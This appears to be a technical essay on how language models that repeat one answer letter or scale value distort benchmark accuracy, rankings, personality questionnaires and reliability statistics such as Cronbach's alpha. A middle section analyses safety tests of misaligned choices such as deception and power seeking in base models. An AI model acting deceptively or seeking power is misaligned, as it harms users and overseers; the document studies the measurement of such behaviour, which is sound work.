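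A constant answer can score much higher on tests with two labels. When Malik and colleagues switched to a text readout, their compressed model gave the same label every time on three such tests, scoring 62.7% on yes/no reading questions, 69.7% on spotting paraphrases and 65.7% on judging grammar. Each score equals the share of the more common label. The uncompressed model had the same three scores, so someone who compared only the scores before and after compression would conclude that it had preserved 100% of these abilities. On a test of what a pronoun refers to, both versions scored 36.5%, the score a model would get by always giving the less common label.

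An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the score of the best constant answer alongside the chance score, as *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) does. The paper scores constant letters and constant labels separately, because shuffling the options stops a constant letter from scoring well but doesn't affect a constant label. On one of its tests, the best constant letter scores 51.1% and the best constant label 82.3%.

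### Scores that repeat and errors that coincide

If a model always chooses the same letter, its score depends only on the answer key, so running the test again doesn't reveal the problem. As long as the letter doesn't change, the score is exactly the same with a new random seed, at a later training checkpoint, or in another model. This lack of variation can be mistaken for precision. Random guessing would give a slightly different score each time, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 points on MMLU. Identical scores from different models are therefore a good reason to count how often each model chose each letter.

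Two models that always answer A are right and wrong on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate would be 100% for two models that always answer A. One pair in that study reached 99.87%, but both models were wrong on only about 22% of the questions, and models that always give the same letter would normally be wrong far more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of overlapping mistakes that adjusts for chance agreement. An adjustment based only on the two models' accuracies would not remove the effect of a repeated answer, because two independent guessers with the same accuracies would agree far less often.

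If one model always answers A and another always answers D, they are never right on the same question. With MMLU's answer key, the correlation between their correct answers is −0.33. An analyst could easily conclude that the two models know different things and would work well as a pair.

Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that a single model with a strong preference for one letter can distort the analysis of a whole group. Ali had 24 models write answers to 500 MMLU questions, each in all four rotations of the options, and looked for sets of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Such a set might reveal knowledge that some models lack. The strongest pattern was overall skill, and the next strongest followed the letter of the correct answer. When the options rotated, this second pattern moved with the letter (correlations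 of 0.60 to 0.64) and hardly stayed with the question (−0.06 to 0.16).

Much of this second pattern came from Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time in the original order. Removing that model reduced the pattern's eigenvalue, a measure of its strength, from 49.9 to 35.0. Removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. A weaker letter pattern remained without Llama-3.2-1B, so other models also contributed.

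Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model was right in all four rotations. A model that always answers A scores 0% under this rule. Guessing with any fixed letter preference succeeds on at most one question in 256, instead of about one in four. With this scoring, only a marginal pattern beyond overall skill remained.

Repeated sampling from one model can also create shared errors. When all the questions in a pass shared a random seed, groups of questions succeeded or failed together, because the same random numbers pushed many answers towards the same letter. Ali detected no such groups in twelve runs where every answer had its own seed.

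### Moving the correct answers

Zheng and colleagues tested how much scores depend on the position of the correct answers by moving them all to A, then to B, C and D. A model that always gives the same letter would score 100% when that letter is correct and 0% otherwise. Milder preferences also changed scores a lot. With all the correct answers at A, the base model Llama-30B outscored the post-trained gpt-3.5-turbo, although it had been 14 points behind on the original test.

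*When Benchmarks are Targets* repeated the experiment with eleven models. The table combines results from both papers, all on MMLU with no solved examples.

| Model | Kind | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Post-trained | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Yi-6B | Base | 61.1% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 63.1% |
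| Falcon-40B | Base | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Post-trained | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |

The two Falcon models have nearly the same original score but opposite weaknesses. Further training changed the favoured letter in both the Falcon and the Llama pair. Yi-6B is both the smallest and the steadiest model in the table.

These swings barely show in the original score because they average out when the answer key is roughly balanced. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* found that models' original scores were very close to the average of their scores for the four answer positions, even for models that avoided D.

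Moore and colleagues scored models by their lowest accuracy across four versions of MMLU. In each version, one letter is never correct and the right answer falls on the other three equally often. Random guessing earns 25% under this rule, and a model that always gives the same letter gets 0%. GPT-2 scored 0.7% when A was never correct and between 32.4% and 33.6% in the other three versions. Those three scores are well above 25%, even though the model used almost nothing from the questions.

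They also tried scoring each letter in a separate prompt. The prompt names one letter ("answer choice A is the"), and the evaluator compares how probable the word "best" is after each. This raised GPT-2's score on the version without A from 0.7% to 13.4%, still well below guessing. Llama 3's ordinary MMLU score fell from 57.4% to 34.1%. Its scores on the four versions also spread further apart, ranging from 31.4% to 45.0% instead of from 56.0% to 62.9%, which suggests that its letter preference had become stronger.

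### What reordering does to accuracy and rankings

Shuffling the options at random is a gentler test, because the correct answers stay spread over the letters. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) shuffled MMLU's answer options twice and tested ten models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, four of them base models. They gave credit for a question only if the model answered it correctly in both the original and the shuffled version, then averaged the scores over the two shuffles. Scores fell by 6.2% to 27.2% of their original value.

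The title is a little misleading, because this score counts only questions answered correctly in both versions and so cannot exceed accuracy on the original. Guessing accounts for much of the drop. Suppose a model reliably answers a share $\kappa$ of the questions correctly and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Its ordinary accuracy is $\kappa + (1-\kappa)/4$, but the share it answers correctly in both versions is only $\kappa + (1-\kappa)/16$.

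| Post-trained model | Ordinary accuracy | Expected in both versions | Observed in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7% | 39.6% | 38.0% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7% | 43.4% | 39.8% |

When the answer options are shuffled, only Falcon's score falls clearly more than guessing would predict. A preference for certain letters could explain the extra drop, but shuffling also puts lists of numbers out of order. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU's questions originally listed their options in a logical order. On problem-solving subjects, where lists of numbers are common, Gemma's score fell by 42.9%.

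The rule exposes collapse, because a model that always answered A would drop from about 23% to about 6%, but a random guesser's score would show the same drop.

Because models differ in which letter they choose most often, reordering the answers can also change which model scores highest. Among the eleven models in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Llama-2-7B came last on the original test and first when every correct answer was at A. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.455. Random shuffling, which favours no letter, still moved Yi-6B from third to ninth. That experiment used about 300 questions across three subjects, so each score had a standard error of nearly 3 points, and some of the movement was probably noise.

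In newer tests, irrelevant changes to the prompt still affect how models rank. When *Brittlebench* (2026) padded prompts with quotation marks and line breaks, the resulting rankings of six open models had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original order. Large post-trained models can be much less sensitive to answer position. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested whether Claude 4.1 Opus, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 could be steered towards option B on medical questions, and they chose a wrong answer at B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

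### Tests with two possible actions

On tests of opinions and behaviour, a model that always gives the same letter appears to be expressing an attitude. Khatun and Brown originally listed "Yes" as option A in every question, so a model that always answered A seemed to endorse every conspiracy theory and stereotype on their list until they reordered the options.

Many safety tests describe a situation and offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. A model that always answers A gets a misalignment score of 0% if the aligned action always comes first, and 100% if it always comes second. If the evaluator asks every question in both orders, the score is exactly 50%. This avoids falsely reassuring or alarming the evaluator, who could still mistake 50% for a sign that the model is neutral between the two actions.

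Partial collapse pulls a score towards the same figure. Suppose a model repeats a letter in both orders on a share $c$ of the questions, and chooses by content on the rest, where it is misaligned at a rate $m$. Its score over both orders is

$$s = \frac{c}{2} + (1-c)\,m$$

If $m$ is 10% and $c$ is 50%, the score $s$ is 30%. Two models whose choices by content are equally aligned can therefore differ in $s$ because one chooses by letter more often.

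The formula also limits how much a letter can explain. Every question on which the letter decides contributes one aligned and one misaligned choice, so neither total can be smaller than $c/2$:

$$c \le 2\min(s,\, 1-s)$$

A score of 50% is compatible with total collapse. At 9%, a repeated letter can account for at most 18% of the questions.

### The Alignment Pretraining tests

The study by Tice and colleagues illustrates these limits. They gave their 6.9-billion-parameter base models 4,174 questions, written by Claude Opus 4.5, that each offered two actions and covered topics such as deception and power seeking. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, they also generated training documents in which AI systems faced similar situations. They generated no such documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The last column applies the limit above to the article questions.

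| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Largest share a repeated letter could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 89% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 98% |
| Documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 18% |

Collapse onto a letter can't explain the scores of 9% and 6%, but the other scores, taken alone, are consistent with a good deal of it. For example, the unfiltered and filtered models could both give misaligned answers 25% of the time when choosing by content. If the unfiltered model repeated a letter on 80% of the questions and the filtered one on 24%, they would still score 45% and 31%.

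Tice and colleagues report enough to reject that explanation. They used four prompt layouts, each with the answer options in both orders, for eight variants in all. Some layouts they tried caused a strong order bias, but they report that with most of the prompts they used, the models chose the first option 40% to 60% of the time. A model that answered A regardless of order on 80% of the questions would choose the first option about 90% of the time.

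The standard errors are further evidence that a strong preference for one letter can't explain the difference between the models, even though the unfiltered model had the largest order bias of the group. In the invented example, that model would be misaligned 85% of the time in one order and 5% in the other. This would give a standard error of about 15 points across the eight variants, but the reported standard error is 2 points.

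They also measured the misalignment rate and the preference for the first option every 2,000 steps through midtraining, the last stage of base-model training. The models first practiced multiple-choice questions in this stage, so a change in the misalignment rate could reflect new skill with the format as well as a new disposition. In the model trained on documents about misaligned AI, the rate dropped substantially within the first 2,000 steps, although the share of such documents stayed the same. The researchers were surprised by the drop and could not explain it, but their measurements at least make it possible to check whether the preference for the first option changed at the same time.

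The averages cannot rule out that a model is choosing by letter, because its choices can cancel out. A model could answer A in both orders on half the questions and B in both orders on the other half. It would then choose the first option 50% of the time, have the same misalignment rate in each order, and score 50%. Random guessing gives nearly the same figures. Only a question-by-question measure, such as the flip rate, would show that the model had not based its answers on the content. This matters for the scores of 45% and 51%, but hardly at all for the 9%.

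Reversing the options doesn't control for wording either, and the documents about aligned AI might have taught the model to favour dutiful-sounding phrases. The low score on the textbook questions is evidence that the model isn't simply recalling scenarios from the documents, but one model wrote both sets of questions, so they may share stylistic cues.

### When near-chance scores have two readings

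Tice and colleagues also gave the base models TRAIT, a personality test of 8,000 questions. Each question has four possible responses, two typical of someone high in a trait and two typical of someone low in it. One question is whether it is acceptable to destroy a person's business in revenge, and the responses range from talking the matter over to hacking the business. The score is the share of answers that are high responses, as measured by the letter readout. Random guessing scores about 50%, and so does always giving the same letter if high and low responses appear equally often at that letter.

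The model trained with most discussion of AI removed tended to score closer to chance than the unfiltered one. The paper suggests that its scores on the "dark" traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy reflect a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, and that its scores on the five broad traits of ordinary personality, such as openness, reflect a neutral expectation about AI systems. Both readings are plausible, but a score near 50% doesn't favour either. A well-behaved model should score low on the dark traits, so a model that scores near 50% because it doesn't understand the questions can appear to have bad character.

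An inability to use answer letters is a less likely cause of the near-chance score. The filtered and unfiltered models both scored 53% on MMLU after identical post-training, and the filtered base model had the smaller order bias in the two-action tests. An evaluator could begin to separate the remaining explanations by reordering each question's responses. If the model kept choosing the same texts, its near-chance score would reflect a stable mixture of high and low responses. If its choices changed, it might have misunderstood the responses, or understood them and had no preference. The evaluator could also ask, in the same format, which response a ruthless person would give, which would help to distinguish a lack of preference from a lack of understanding.

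## How one repeated answer produces a human-looking personality profile

A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so an evaluator can't tell that a model is ignoring the statements by checking whether it scores at chance. Researchers instead compare the model's scores with people's, and a model that gives the same answer to every statement can come close to the human averages. The questionnaires discussed here measure the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

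### Early claims of personality in language models

In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) built the Machine Personality Inventory from a public pool of questionnaire items. Its versions range from 15 to about 1,000 items, and all use the accuracy scale described earlier. A model's score for a trait is its average, from 1 to 5, over that trait's items. They gave the 120-item version to five models and compared the scores with those of 619,150 people.

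The researchers knew that a model could reach ordinary averages by repeating one answer, so they also required its item scores within a trait to vary no more than a typical person's. They called this internal consistency. GPT-3 and T0++, an 11-billion-parameter post-trained model, met this standard, and GPT-3's averages for openness, extraversion and agreeableness were all within 0.2 points of the human ones. The paper concluded that large language models have personality to some extent. It also reported that GPT-3 could take on a chosen trait when prompted, and that most human raters recognised the trait in the model's short essays.

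Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, tested GPT-2 and BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. For each of 50 statements, such as "I am always the life of the party", they recorded which adverb, from "never" to "always", the model gave the highest probability. Both models scored within 26 percentile points of the human median on every trait. They suggest that the models had picked up the population's traits from their training text. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022) likewise concluded that models have varied traits that reflect their training data.

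### Lettered options in two orders

Song and colleagues tested whether such questionnaires work on language models. They gave five base models 989 statements from the largest version of the Machine Personality Inventory. One version of their lettered prompts listed the five answers from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", and the other reversed them, but the letters always ran from A to E. Studies of people find that reversing the scale does not change the results, so the researchers treated agreement between the two orders as a minimum requirement for a valid test.

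The researchers chose prompts in a way that should have made collapse less likely. For each model, they tried 36 prompt wordings on 50 statements and kept the wording with the highest mutual information between statement and answer. The table shows each model's most frequent answer with that prompt.

| Base model | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | A, Very Accurate: 73.9% | C, Neither: 88.2% |
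| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | D, Moderately Inaccurate: 79.5% | A, Very Inaccurate: 83.9% |
| OPT-13B | A, Very Accurate: 87.5% | A, Very Inaccurate: 98.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | A, Very Accurate: 98.9% | A, Very Inaccurate: 100% |
| OPT-30B | D, Moderately Inaccurate: 93.1% | D, Moderately Accurate: 100% |

People spread their answers much more evenly, and no option received more than 30% of theirs.

The three largest models kept the same letter when the answer texts were reordered. The two smallest changed letters, so their preferences depended on how the prompt was arranged. Even OPT-30B, which otherwise preferred D, chose A for 96% of the statements in one shuffled order, where A stood for "Moderately Accurate". The appendix covers ten more models, four of which, with 117 to 350 million parameters, chose A for every statement in both orders.

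The trait scores showed little sign of this. With the options in their original order, GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-30B each scored within about 0.8 points of the human average on all five traits. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 3.38 on openness, compared with the human average of 3.44.

### The same questionnaire without letters

The researchers then removed the letters and scored the full text of each answer. Reversing the list now made almost no difference, so the models passed the symmetry test, but only because each model gave the same answer to almost every statement. Four of the five models chose "Very Accurate" for every statement in all five orders tried. The fifth, GPT-NeoX-20B, chose "Very Inaccurate" for at least 99.4% of the statements in every order.

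Smaller models did not repeat a single answer more consistently than larger ones in this format. When the list was reversed, OPT-125M chose "Very Accurate" for only 68% of the statements and "Very Inaccurate" for the rest. All the models in the appendix chose "Very Accurate" most often in every order, though not always for every statement.

The four unanimous models come from three developers and range from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Their five trait scores and five standard deviations are still identical to two decimal places, because these figures depend only on the questionnaire.

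### Deriving the profile

Let $p$ be the share of a trait's items that are forward-keyed, and let $c$ be the value of the repeated answer, from 5 for "Very Accurate" to 1 for "Very Inaccurate". Every forward-keyed item scores $c$ and every reverse-keyed item scores $6-c$, so the trait score is

$$\text{mean} = pc + (1-p)(6-c) = 3 + (2p-1)(c-3)$$

If half the items are forward-keyed, $2p-1$ is 0 and the score is exactly 3, whichever answer the model repeats. The further $p$ is from one half, the further a repeated answer can move the score from the middle of the scale. Average human scores are also fairly near the middle, so the model's profile can look like a human one.

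The item scores take only two values, which are $|2c-6|$ apart. Their standard deviation is therefore

$$\text{SD} = |2c-6|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The published scores are enough to recover $p$. A model that always chose "Very Accurate" scored 3.38 for openness. With $c=5$ the mean is $1+4p$, so

$$p = \frac{3.38-1}{4} = 0.595$$

and the predicted standard deviation is

$$4\sqrt{0.595 \times 0.405} \approx 1.96$$

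Song and colleagues report 1.97. Software often divides by one less than the number of items when computing a standard deviation, and with roughly 200 items per trait, that would account for the difference.

The same $p$ also predicts the scores for other repeated answers. For "Moderately Accurate", it gives a mean of 3.19 and a standard deviation of 0.98. These exactly match OPT-30B's figures in the reversed lettered test, where the model gave that answer every time. The next table extends the calculation to all five traits.

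| Trait | Forward-keyed items | Always Very Accurate | Always Moderately Accurate | Always Moderately Inaccurate | Always Very Inaccurate | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59.5% | 3.38 | 3.19 | 2.81 | 2.62 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 52.5% | 3.10 | 3.05 | 2.95 | 2.90 | 3.60 |
| Extraversion | 57.0% | 3.28 | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.72 | 3.41 |
| Agreeableness | 48.0% | 2.92 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 3.08 | 3.66 |
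| Neuroticism | 65.5% | 3.62 | 3.31 | 2.69 | 2.38 | 2.80 |

A model that always chooses "Very Accurate" looks about as open and outgoing as the average person and considerably more neurotic. Its neuroticism score is high because nearly two thirds of the questionnaire's neuroticism items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the score.

How human the standard deviations look depends on which answer the model repeats. A model that always picks the same end of the scale gets a standard deviation of 1.9 to 2.0 on every trait, about twice the human figure. One that always picks "Moderately Accurate", or always picks "Moderately Inaccurate", gets 0.95 to 1.00, close to the human figures of about 1. OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93% of the lettered statements, so both its averages and its standard deviations looked human.

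### Two orders that sum to six

The formula also provides a check for models that repeat a letter. When the scale is reversed, a letter that meant $c$ now means $6-c$, and the trait score changes from its old value to 6 minus that value. The two scores must therefore sum to 6. GPT-NeoX-20B's lettered scores come very close:

| Trait | Original order | Reversed order | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.38 | 2.62 | 6.00 |
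| Conscientiousness | 3.06 | 2.90 | 5.96 |
| Extraversion | 3.23 | 2.72 | 5.95 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | 3.08 | 5.97 |
| Neuroticism | 3.60 | 2.38 | 5.98 |

The sums fall slightly short because the model chose D for 1.1% of the statements in the original order. The check is weak for traits such as agreeableness, since any two scores near 3 sum to about 6. Neuroticism is a stronger test, because the model appears much more neurotic than the average person in one order and calmer in the other. A respondent who answered based on what the statements said would get roughly the same score in both orders.

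### Blank statements and calibration

To find the source of the repeated answers, Song and colleagues left the statement blank and kept the rest of the prompt. Each of the five models gave the answer it had given most often to real statements, with and without letters. The researchers concluded that the prompt determined the answer in advance and that the models could not take a statement's meaning into account.

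The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong for some of the lettered results. GPT-2 XL did not give its usual answer on 26% of the statements, and GPT-Neo did not on 21%, so the statements had some effect on their answers.

For the prompts without letters, the researchers next tried to remove the preference by calibration, which here meant dividing each answer's probability by its probability when the statement was blank. The answers became much more varied. GPT-2 XL, which had always chosen "Very Accurate", now chose it for 26% of the statements and "Moderately Accurate" for 48%.

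Before calibration, the models had ignored the statements and given stable answers in either order. After calibration, their answers varied but depended on the order of the options. Reversing the list changed OPT-13B's most common answer from "Moderately Accurate" (70%) to "Neither" (58%). It also raised GPT-Neo's conscientiousness score from 3.14 to 3.60 and its neuroticism score from 2.23 to 2.77. Song and colleagues took this as further evidence that the questionnaires are unsuitable for language models.

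OPT-30B is a partial exception in the paper's appendix. After calibration, it scored between 3.02 and 3.19 for openness and between 2.33 and 2.67 for neuroticism across all five orders. Both traits have more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items, so a mix of answers that ignored the statements would push both scores to the same side of 3. The statements therefore had some influence in every order. A tendency to agree with pleasant-sounding statements would also raise openness and lower neuroticism, so the scores don't establish that the model has a personality.

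### How the early claims hold up

The formulas cast doubt on any claim that rests on human-looking averages. They also reveal a gap in the safeguard that Jiang and colleagues used. Their paper gives "all B" as an example of a repeated answer that would unavoidably produce a high variance. But B is "Moderately Accurate", and always choosing it can never give a variance above 1. On their 120-item questionnaire, the variance would be between 0.75 and 1.00 depending on the trait, while the human values are between 0.98 and 1.13, so a model that always answered B would have passed. A later version of the paper uses "A" as the example, and the argument is correct for that answer. But always choosing the midpoint would still give a variance of 0, the best possible result.

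The safeguard did catch one collapsed model, BART, which Jiang and colleagues correctly judged to have no stable personality. BART is a smaller model that its developers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 4.00 for extraversion and 2.17 for agreeableness, which reads like the profile of someone outgoing and difficult. All five of its trait scores and all five variances are what the formulas predict for a model that always chooses "Very Accurate". That answer gives 4.00 for extraversion on the 120-item version because three quarters of the extraversion items are forward-keyed. It gives only 3.28 on the longer version, so shortening the questionnaire makes the model appear more extraverted.

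A repeated answer can't explain their results for GPT-3, however. GPT-3 scored 4.38 for conscientiousness, and no constant answer could have scored above 3.17 on those items, so the model must have answered forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements differently. But this is weak evidence about base models, because the paper's references don't make clear whether this GPT-3 was the base model or one that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The later version also says that post-training is important for personality to emerge. The two models that were clearly base models, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B, failed the consistency test.

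GPT-NeoX-20B's scores also depended heavily on the prompt and readout, and they reveal little about the model's character. In the later version of the paper, which sampled the model's replies at a low temperature, it scored between 2.98 and 3.05 on every trait of the longest questionnaire, with standard deviations of 1.34 to 1.41. Choosing among the five answers at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Song and colleagues obtained standard deviations of 1.91 to 1.99 from the same model with the lettered answers in their original order.

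Caron and Srivastava were more cautious, warning that some adverbs might be more common in the training text and so bias the models' absolute scores. Their scoring key makes this a serious concern. Trait scores run from 0 to 40, and extraversion has five positively keyed and five reverse-keyed items, so repeating any adverb gives exactly 20, the human median. Answering "always" to every item would also match the median for conscientiousness and fall one point short of it for openness. GPT-2 was not simply repeating one adverb, because it scored 29 for conscientiousness and a constant answer can score at most 24. But a score near the human median is still weak evidence that a model has absorbed human traits.

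Their main evidence was that the scores changed when they put other text before the questionnaire. After a sentence such as "I am never the life of the party", the scores tended to move in the expected direction. The correlation between expected and observed changes was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. A fully collapsed model's scores would not have changed. But copying could explain part of the effect. If a model repeated the adverb from the added sentence in every item, its score would move in the expected direction whenever that sentence was keyed in the same direction as most items for its trait. The researchers corrected only for copying into the identical item, which lowered the correlations to 0.25 and 0.40.

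In another of their experiments, they gave GPT-2 people's descriptions of their own personalities, and its scores then correlated with those people's questionnaire scores at up to 0.48. Copying is a less likely explanation for this result. GPT-2 can evidently respond to personality information in some formats, and completing an ordinary sentence is closer to its training than choosing from a rating scale. But these results suggest that its scores depend heavily on the text that comes first, which is hard to reconcile with the model having a stable personality.

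### Post-trained models and other kinds of test

Post-training makes a model more likely to answer a questionnaire, but does not make the scores stable. In a follow-up paper, *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) found that base models left to write freely tended to continue the questionnaire with more questions. They therefore tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models, using 300 statements and three prompts from earlier studies. The prompts worded the same request for ratings differently, and this produced significantly different scores for most traits and models. Reversing the scale also changed the scores.

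Song and colleagues argued that a better test would describe a situation and look at how the model reacts, instead of asking it to rate itself. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which introduced the TRAIT test, similarly questions whether self-ratings predict what a model does in realistic situations. TRAIT asks about such situations, but a model that repeats one letter can still get a moderate-looking score near 50%.

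## Why reliability statistics can reward a repeated answer

Psychologists expect a questionnaire to be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, as well as to produce sensible average scores. A respondent who takes it twice should answer in much the same way, and items meant to measure the same trait should agree with one another. A model that ignores the statements and gives the same answer each time can do well on both tests.

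### Repeating the test

Retest agreement is the share of items that get the same answer on two occasions. A fully collapsed model scores 100%, but so does any other model if the evaluator picks the most probable option and repeats the prompt exactly. The figure is informative only if the evaluator samples the answers or changes something between the two runs.

A strong preference produces high agreement even with sampling. Suppose a model answers 5 on a five-step scale 95% of the time and gives each of the other numbers 1.25% of the time, whatever the statement. The expected agreement between two runs is

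$$0.95^2 + 4 \times 0.0125^2 \approx 0.90$$

People repeat their own answers less often than the invented model does, so this measure rates the model as more reliable than a person. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung et al., 2026) compared nine post-trained models with the people whose survey answers the models had to simulate. In one personality dataset, people gave the same answer to two identically worded items about 73% of the time.

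Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that the answer frequencies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the invented model both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. For a model that always answers 5, both are 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. An evaluator who finds perfect agreement and an undefined kappa should suspect a constant answer.

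Comparing a model's answers to opposite statements can show whether it follows their content, which retest agreement can't. In the same dataset, Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but on about 21% of pairs of opposite statements its two answers fell on the same side of the midpoint, compared with about 8% for people. Chidichimo and colleagues note that such a pair of answers isn't always illogical, since behaviour varies with the situation. A model that always answered 5 would score 100% on both measures, so Scout was far from collapse. But it repeated its answers and contradicted itself more often than people did, which shows that a model can give repeatable answers without following the content closely.

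### Changing the prompt between runs

Base models look less reliable than post-trained ones when the test conditions vary. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and to the post-trained version of each. One was the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality test, and the other measured self-regulation. They used three system prompts, three sampling temperatures and three runs, for 27 outputs per item. The post-trained models' scores varied significantly less on all six traits except agreeableness. The paper reports the drop in variability as 40% to 45% in the text but 60% to 66% in a figure caption.

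This is consistent with the evidence that base models collapse, because a model whose answer probabilities don't depend on the statements can still give varied answers when the evaluator samples them, if those probabilities are fairly even. Han and colleagues describe the lower variability of the post-trained models as a consolidation of personality traits, but a response bias that stayed the same across prompts would also reduce the variability.

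The other evidence is harder to attribute to a simple bias. In the post-trained models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism. A tendency to agree with everything would usually raise the neuroticism score too, because agreeing with most of that scale's items raises the score. But either a preference for flattering answers or a real trait would fit all five results.

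Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured which parts of a prompt the answers depend on. They tested 13 post-trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each playing five personas. For every persona and item, they tried five versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the item's wording and the answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. The versions were meant to be equivalent, so only the change of persona should have affected the answers much.

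On the Big Five Inventory, two equivalent prompts gave answer distributions that differed on average by 0.5 to 1.05 steps of the five-step scale, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or the answer symbols usually had more effect than rewording the persona or the item. The persona had almost no effect in the smallest models. Its effect grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters, the supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation than the persona did on some items.

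The results for Llama-3.2-1B show how this can mislead. Its answers barely changed when some parts of the prompt were changed, which Schwager and colleagues interpret as a failure to process those parts rather than as robustness. Changing the answer symbols did change its answers, and its overall instability was the second highest of the 13 models. An evaluator who reworded the items but kept the same symbols could have concluded that the model had very stable views.

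### Cronbach's alpha

Retest agreement can be computed for a single respondent. Cronbach's alpha, the most common statistic for agreement among items, can only be computed for a group because it depends on correlations across respondents. Two items correlate positively if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Before computing alpha on a five-step scale, researchers recode each reverse-keyed answer $x$ as $6-x$, so that a high number always means more of the trait.

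*Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* gives the standardised version of the formula. With $n$ items whose average correlation with one another is $\bar r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

Adding items raises alpha even when their average correlation stays the same. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81, and 60 such items have an alpha of 0.96. Alpha is negative when the average correlation is negative, although introductions such as *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* describe it as a number between 0 and 1.

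A high alpha means that respondents differ from one another in the same way on item after item. This might be because the items all reflect the same trait, or because the respondents differ in which number they prefer, and alpha can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Alpha for models that never change their answer

If one model always answers 5, its answers have no variance, so the correlations and alpha are undefined. The same is true of a group of models that all repeat the same number.

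The result is very different if the models repeat different numbers. Take five models, the first of which always answers 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, every item receives the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the five models in turn. Every pair of items correlates perfectly, so $\bar r$ is 1 and

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)} = 1$$

The questionnaire appears to be perfectly reliable although none of the models used a single statement.

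Reverse-keyed items remove this illusion. After recoding, they receive 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from the same five models, so each correlates at −1 with every forward-keyed item and at +1 with the other reverse-keyed ones. If half of the $n$ items are reverse-keyed, there are $n(n-2)/4$ pairs with the same keying and $n^2/4$ pairs with opposite keying. The average over all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs is

$$\bar r = \frac{n(n-2)/4 - n^2/4}{n(n-1)/2} = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

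That is −0.33 for four items and −0.017 for 60. This value makes the denominator of alpha 0, so alpha is undefined again. Any constant answer averages 3 on a balanced scale, so every model now has the same total score.

Many questionnaires lie between these extremes. If a share $p_r$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the same counting gives

$$\bar r = \frac{n(1-2p_r)^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

The table shows what a group of constant responders would score.

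| Reverse-keyed items | Average correlation, 10 items | Alpha, 10 items | Average correlation, 60 items | Alpha, 60 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 40% | −0.07 | −1.67 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 50% | −0.11 | Undefined | −0.02 | Undefined |

A few reverse-keyed items offer little protection on a long questionnaire. With 60 items, alpha stays above 0.9 even when 30% of them are reverse-keyed.

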